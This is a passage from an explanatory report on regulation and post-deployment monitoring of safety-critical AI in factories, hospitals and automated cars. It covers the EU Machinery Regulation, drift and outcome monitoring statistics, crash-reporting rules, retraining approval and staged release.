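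None of these experiments shows how often a detector misses workers who crouch, kneel or stand behind equipment in a working factory, so there is little public evidence on the most important point. Makers may have such figures for their own products, but buyers can't rely on unpublished figures.

### Injury records

Accident records can't yet supply the missing evidence. Sanders, Sener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, found 77 robot accidents in US reports of severe injuries from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of them, and most of the 66 resulting injuries were amputated fingers or broken bones in the head or torso. The other 23 accidents involved mobile robots and led to 27 injuries, mostly broken bones in the legs or feet.

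These categories don't show how many accidents happened in collaborative applications, or whether an AI system failed to detect someone. The reports also leave out minor injuries, so a robot that regularly bruised people by exceeding its contact limits might never appear in them. Without the number of hours that robots worked near people, nobody can calculate an accident rate from the 77 accidents. The same problem arises when self-driving companies don't publish their mileage.

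Counting robot-related injuries more accurately would require better records. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health complained in Claims Journal (2019) that there were no standard codes for these injuries. For *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001-2020* (2026), researchers had to find cases by searching a claims database for keywords.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

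The EU will require outside checks on some AI safety components from 20 January 2027, when Regulation 2023/1230 on machinery replaces the current Machinery Directive. IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* explains that the EU corrected the date from 14 January within days of publishing the regulation.

Most machine makers will still be able to assess their own products. Some products must be assessed by a notified body, including safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". If such a system is built into a machine, the notified body has to assess only that system. A robot with an AI planner and a conventional laser scanner would probably avoid this requirement, because the planner does not perform the safety function.

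It is unclear whether "self-evolving" includes a network that stops learning before the maker sells it. Cristal Standards (2025) argues that it does, because the network's behaviour comes from machine learning, regardless of when the learning took place. However, the regulation's risk assessment rules refer to hazards from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour during its life, and a fixed network does not evolve. Including fixed networks makes more sense for safety, because they can miss a crouching worker just as easily as networks that keep learning, and exempting them would leave out many of the detectors a maker might want to use.

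The answer probably also affects which AI requirements a maker will have to meet. The Commission must add AI requirements to the machinery law by August 2028, but only for high-risk AI. Under the AI Act, a safety component generally counts as high-risk only if its product needs an outside assessment. If a fixed network does not count as "self-evolving", it could be exempt from both assessment by a notified body and the new requirements.

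The July 2026 amendment to the AI Act did not postpone the Machinery Regulation, so notified bodies may have to assess AI safety components for up to 19 months before the detailed AI requirements apply. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that the general health and safety requirements still apply in full during this time. But those requirements set no limit on how many half-hidden workers a detector may miss, so two notified bodies could reach different conclusions about the same product.

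The amendment also lets EU countries allow real-world tests of high-risk AI for machinery, according to the text on EUR-Lex. A country that allows them must set detailed rules to protect people during the tests. A maker could then run a camera network in a working factory while a certified scanner controlled the robot, and count the people the scanner detected but the network missed. A second sensor at another height would help find anyone both had missed.

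## What can monitoring after deployment add?

The best evidence from live use comes from comparing a system's answers with the truth. For example, a factory could use a second sensor to count the people its camera missed. In most settings, this evidence arrives slowly. A hospital or carmaker can check a system's inputs and outputs much sooner, but neither check shows directly whether the answers are right.

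### Changes in the inputs

Drift detection compares all the inputs from a recent week or month with a reference collection, usually the data on which the maker tested the system. The runtime detectors described earlier instead check one input at a time.

A hospital might track the make of scanner, the brightness of the images and the patients' ages. Suppose 30 percent of the test scans came from one make of scanner, but 45 percent of last week's 200 scans did. Chance alone would typically move that share by about 3 percentage points, so a rise of 15 points is almost certainly real. The hospital can detect this change without waiting for any diagnoses.

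The alarm shows that the patients or machines have changed, but the change may be harmless. With 100,000 scans, even a rise from 30 to 30.5 percent would be statistically clear, though it would rarely matter. A hospital that tracks 100 measurements, each with a 1 percent chance of a false alarm per week, should also expect about one false alarm a week.

Drift detection can also miss concept drift, in which the correct answer for the same image changes. The software can then get worse even though its inputs look the same.

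### Changes in the outputs

The simplest check on outputs is to count how many patients the software flags. If a clinic sees 200 patients a week, two of whom have cancer, software with a sensitivity and specificity of 90 percent would flag 10.8 percent of them. If specificity dropped to 80 percent, the software would flag 20.7 percent, and the clinic would notice within days.

If sensitivity dropped to 80 percent instead, the software would flag 10.7 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting such a small change, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the clinic would need data from almost 600,000 patients, which would take 57 years to collect. Counting flags is therefore a good way to detect a surge in false positives, like the one in the London mammography run, but almost useless for detecting a rise in missed cancers.

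### Comparison with true outcomes

To notice a fall in sensitivity, the clinic has to count the cancers the software missed. It could wait for 78 confirmed cancers and raise the alarm if the software missed 13 or more. These numbers come from the binomial distribution, which assumes that the cases are independent.

| True sensitivity | Expected misses in 78 cancers | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
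| 90% | 7.8 | 4.5% |
| 80% | 15.6 | 81% |

At two cancers a week, the test takes 39 weeks. If sensitivity falls at the start of that period, the software will miss about eight more cancers than it would have before, and the test still has a 19 percent chance of not raising the alarm. Larger falls are much easier to detect. To detect a fall to 50 percent, the clinic could raise the alarm at three misses in eight cancers. This test takes four weeks and has similar error rates.

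A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart keeps a running score, which avoids wasting some of the early evidence while waiting for a fixed number of cases. The clinic could add six points for each cancer the software misses and subtract one for each it finds, never letting the score go below zero, and raise the alarm at 24 points. While sensitivity stays at 90 percent, false alarms occur on average once every 429 cancers, or about every four years. If sensitivity falls to 80 percent, the alarm comes after 46 cancers on average, or 23 weeks.

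Pooling results from twenty such clinics is faster still, because together they would see 78 cancers in two weeks. But if the software gets worse at only one clinic, the pooled sensitivity falls only from 90 to 89.5 percent, which again hides the problem.

These times assume that the clinic learns straight away which patients have cancer. It usually learns first about the cancers the software found, because those patients have a biopsy within weeks. It may not learn about a missed cancer until the patient develops symptoms.

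This delay can hide a drop in the software's sensitivity. If sensitivity has fallen from 90 to 80 percent, for example, the software finds 80 of every 100 cancers. Suppose a radiologist immediately catches ten of the others and the last ten appear a year later. Until then, the clinic knows of only 90 cancers, so the software appears to have found 89 percent of them, close to its original 90 percent. The fair comparison is with the same early figure from before the fall, which was 95 percent (90 of 95) if the radiologist caught half of the software's misses then too. A clinic that waits a year for complete results before running the 39-week test won't have an answer for about 21 months.

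Radiologists could speed this up by rereading scans that the software cleared, but at 80 percent sensitivity only about one in 450 of those contains a missed cancer. They should find more missed cancers per hour by rereading the scans that came closest to being flagged, as long as the software's scores still roughly rank patients by their likelihood of having cancer.

For some conditions, the true outcome never becomes visible. If a sepsis alert leads a doctor to give treatment that prevents the illness, the records may show the alert as a false alarm.

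### Leading and lagging indicators

Carmakers learn about a crash at once, but serious crashes are rare, so they also track surrogate events like those described earlier. Lagging indicators record outcomes, such as crashes and injuries, and leading indicators record precursors, such as near misses and risky behaviour. A company can tie both kinds of safety performance indicator to particular claims in its safety case.

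In October 2026 the European Commission presented a study of leading indicators to the UN group on automated driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the researchers used 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, an American project that recorded volunteers driving cars fitted with cameras and sensors. They tested how well simple measurements separated crashes from normal driving. Distance headway, the gap to the vehicle in front, had an AUC of 0.883 and time to collision had one of 0.832; guessing would score 0.5.

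*A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (2023) defines time to collision as

time to collision = gap between the vehicles / speed at which the gap is closing

A car 20 metres behind another and closing at 5 m/s will hit it in four seconds if neither changes speed. But if both cars are travelling at 25 m/s, 10 metres apart, the gap isn't closing and the formula gives no warning. If the car in front braked hard, the one behind would travel 12.5 metres during a half-second reaction time and would probably hit it. Some of the other measures in that paper allow for this by assuming that the car in front brakes to a stop. Headway also reveals the danger, but it makes a stationary traffic jam look dangerous too.

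The Commission's figures are encouraging, but some of the separation may be automatic, because the gap always shrinks to nothing just before a rear-end crash. *Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data* (2024) proposes a stricter test. An algorithm works out, for each moment in a recording, whether the car could still have avoided the crash, given what the other vehicles did next. An indicator gets credit only if it warns before the crash becomes unavoidable. A car that approaches a stationary lorry at 14 m/s and can brake at 7 m/s² needs 14 metres to stop, so if it has no room to swerve, a warning less than one second before impact is too late.

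An AUC of 0.883 is also too low to predict individual crashes. If the measurements for crashes and normal driving followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flagged 5 percent of normal driving would catch only about half of the crashes. If one stretch of driving in 100,000 ended in a crash, the threshold would produce nearly 10,000 false alarms for each crash it caught.

The indicator is more useful for comparing software versions or cities. A company could detect a rise in the flagged share from 5 to 6 percent in about 3,100 independent stretches of driving, again with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detection. It would then have to find out whether the rise meant more crashes. The SHRP2 recordings are of human drivers. An automated car might follow closely without much danger because it reacts faster, or keep a generous distance and fail in some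 other way. The Commission plans to extend the analysis to other datasets and to collect data on the road.

### Who has to monitor?

The January 2026 draft of the new UN driving rules, Regulation 185, requires manufacturers to report "critical" and "significant" occurrences to the authorities, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The rules are not in force yet, so no manufacturer has reported under them. The accompanying guidance, with reporting templates and thresholds, is due for adoption in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

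Governments already want to change the reporting rules. In October 2026 Britain complained that the definition of "critical occurrence" was logically inconsistent, that some units and calculations were undefined, and that different templates classified vehicle damage in conflicting ways. These flaws could distort the data. If one manufacturer reports every crash in which a car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h, and another reports only changes of at least 20 km/h, the second will appear safer.

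The Commission proposed objective criteria for each class of occurrence, including thresholds for the change in speed, and wants the rules to include leading indicators. It also proposed an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, and an explicit link from monitoring results to corrective action and a review of the vehicle's approval. That link seems the most valuable of these proposals, because a report doesn't make anyone safer if the authority files it without acting on it.

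In the United States, NHTSA asked in 2026 to extend its crash-reporting scheme for another three years, with simpler requirements and more focus on safety-critical information.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and review experience from the systems' use so that they can correct problems quickly. Under *Chapter IX* of the Act, they must base this on a written post-market monitoring plan, which forms part of the technical documentation. The Commission originally had to provide a template for the plan by February 2026. The July amendment by the European Parliament and Council of the EU replaced that requirement with guidance, including a template, due by 2 September 2027.

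Whether the duty already applies is debatable. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* (2026) lists the monitoring and incident-reporting duties as applying since 2 August 2026 to AI in products such as medical devices. The amendment did not include those articles in its list of postponed rules. But it postponed until August 2028 the rules that determine which of these systems count as high-risk, so it is hard to see which providers an authority could enforce the duties against before then.

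A maker of the imagined scanner therefore mainly has to follow medical device law, which already requires it to monitor its products. Even when the AI Act applies in full, its incident rules will require device makers to report only breaches of fundamental rights, because device law covers injuries.

American law also requires device makers to report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions. Like recalls, these reports can leave out tumours that a device missed if nobody noticed the error. In 2025 the FDA asked hospitals and companies how they measure performance in use, what should trigger a closer look and how to define a decline in performance. FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) acknowledges that makers evaluate many AI devices mainly with retrospective tests or fixed benchmarks, which are "not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". Comments closed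 on 1 December 2025. The request was for discussion only and did not require anyone to run the sort of test described above.

### Does old evidence apply to a new version?

Monitoring often leads to an update, which weakens the evidence that monitoring has produced. Jackson and colleagues argue that statistical evidence from miles driven becomes invalid as soon as anyone changes the code. That seems too strict for a new icon on the passenger's screen, but it is a sensible starting point for driving software, given that Waymo's cars began passing stopped school buses after an update meant to improve how they predicted traffic. D'Amour and colleagues' experiments with random seeds suggest the same caution about applying earlier evidence to a retrained network.

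In the US, device makers normally need a new FDA review for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A maker can instead submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it intends to make, how it will carry out and test each one, and what the risks are. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the maker can then make those changes without applying again. The agency finalised its guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024.

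The scanner's maker might plan to retrain the software on images from a new make of machine. The plan could require the new version to find at least 92 percent of tumours on that machine and to do no worse than before on the old ones. The FDA has accepted only the procedure, so the maker must still measure how well the new version performs, and the plan's value depends on the quality of its tests.

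Even a good test can pass an inadequate system if the maker tries enough times. If a maker tries 20 inadequate versions, each with an independent 5 percent chance of passing by luck, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will pass. A plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or require fresh test cases.

The AI Act has a similar rule for systems that keep learning. Changes that the provider set out during the first conformity assessment do not count as a "substantial modification" and so don't require a new assessment. The Commission plans guidelines on substantial modification, according to a list on IPEX, a website where EU institutions and national parliaments share documents.

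Regression tests can let the maker apply some of the evidence about the old version to the new one. The maker runs both versions on the same stored cases and compares their answers. If they agree on all of 299 randomly chosen tumours, the maker can be 95 percent confident that they disagree on no more than 1 percent of such tumours. Within that limit, the new version's sensitivity is at most one percentage point lower than the old one's, so the results of a clinical trial of the old version still provide a good deal of evidence about the new one.

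A retrained network will rarely agree with the old version on every case. Out of 1,000 tumours, each version might find 900, but the new one might miss 40 that the old one found and find 40 that the old one missed, which would leave the overall score unchanged. If most of the 40 new misses came from one make of scanner, hospitals with that machine would be worse off. Tests on stored cases can also only cover situations that somebody has already recorded.

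### Staged release

In a staged release, the maker gives the update to a few cars or hospitals first, often after a silent run, and releases it more widely only if the results are good. This produces evidence from live conditions while limiting how many people a bad update can reach.

Suppose each car in a fleet of 3,000 drives 200 miles a day, and an update causes a dangerous mistake once in 100,000 miles. If 50 cars get the update first, they will drive 300,000 miles in 30 days and make the mistake three times on average, with a 95 percent chance of making it at least once. If the whole fleet had the update, the cars would make the mistake about 180 times in the same 30 days.

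The first stage would probably miss a mistake that occurs once in 10 million miles, because the 50 cars have only a 3 percent chance of making it in that month. The full fleet would then make it about every 17 days. The first stage also has to include the conditions the full fleet will face, and cars tested only in July would encounter few school buses.

Hospitals can improve the comparison by choosing at random which sites get the update first. A winter rise in recalls at all the sites is probably seasonal, while a rise only at the sites with the new version is probably due to the update. The maker should decide beforehand what result will stop the release, and keep the old version ready to reinstall.

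### Is the public being used as a test subject?

Monitoring finds faults partly by counting the people they have endangered, so some people object that releasing a system and then monitoring it amounts to experimenting on the public. A passenger chooses to get into a driverless car, but a cyclist next to it hasn't agreed to the risk. A patient may never learn that software read her scan, or that her hospital was among the first to get a new version.

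The EU's AI Act generally requires informed consent from people who take part in a real-world test of a high-risk system before it goes on sale, and limits the test to six months, with one possible extension. Once the product is on sale, the provider can learn about the same faults from people who never consented, with no such time limit. Consent would be hard to obtain for a car tested on a public street in any case, because the provider couldn't ask every pedestrian.

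The main reply is that some conditions arise only in service. No test before release can include every kind of flood, or show how radiologists will behave after two years of relying on the software. Also, if a new system would prevent more deaths than it caused, more people would die while its makers tried to rule out every rare failure, which they could never fully do. Staged release limits how many people are exposed while the uncertainty is greatest.

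This is a good reply only when the maker has already done the tests it could do without putting anyone at risk. It doesn't excuse a company whose car shows a fault on a public road that a week of simulation would have revealed. Before the first stage, the maker should also have reasonable evidence that the people exposed will be no worse off than with an ordinary driver or radiologist. The defence is even weaker if the maker then fails to count the system's mistakes, because people bear the risk and nobody learns from it.
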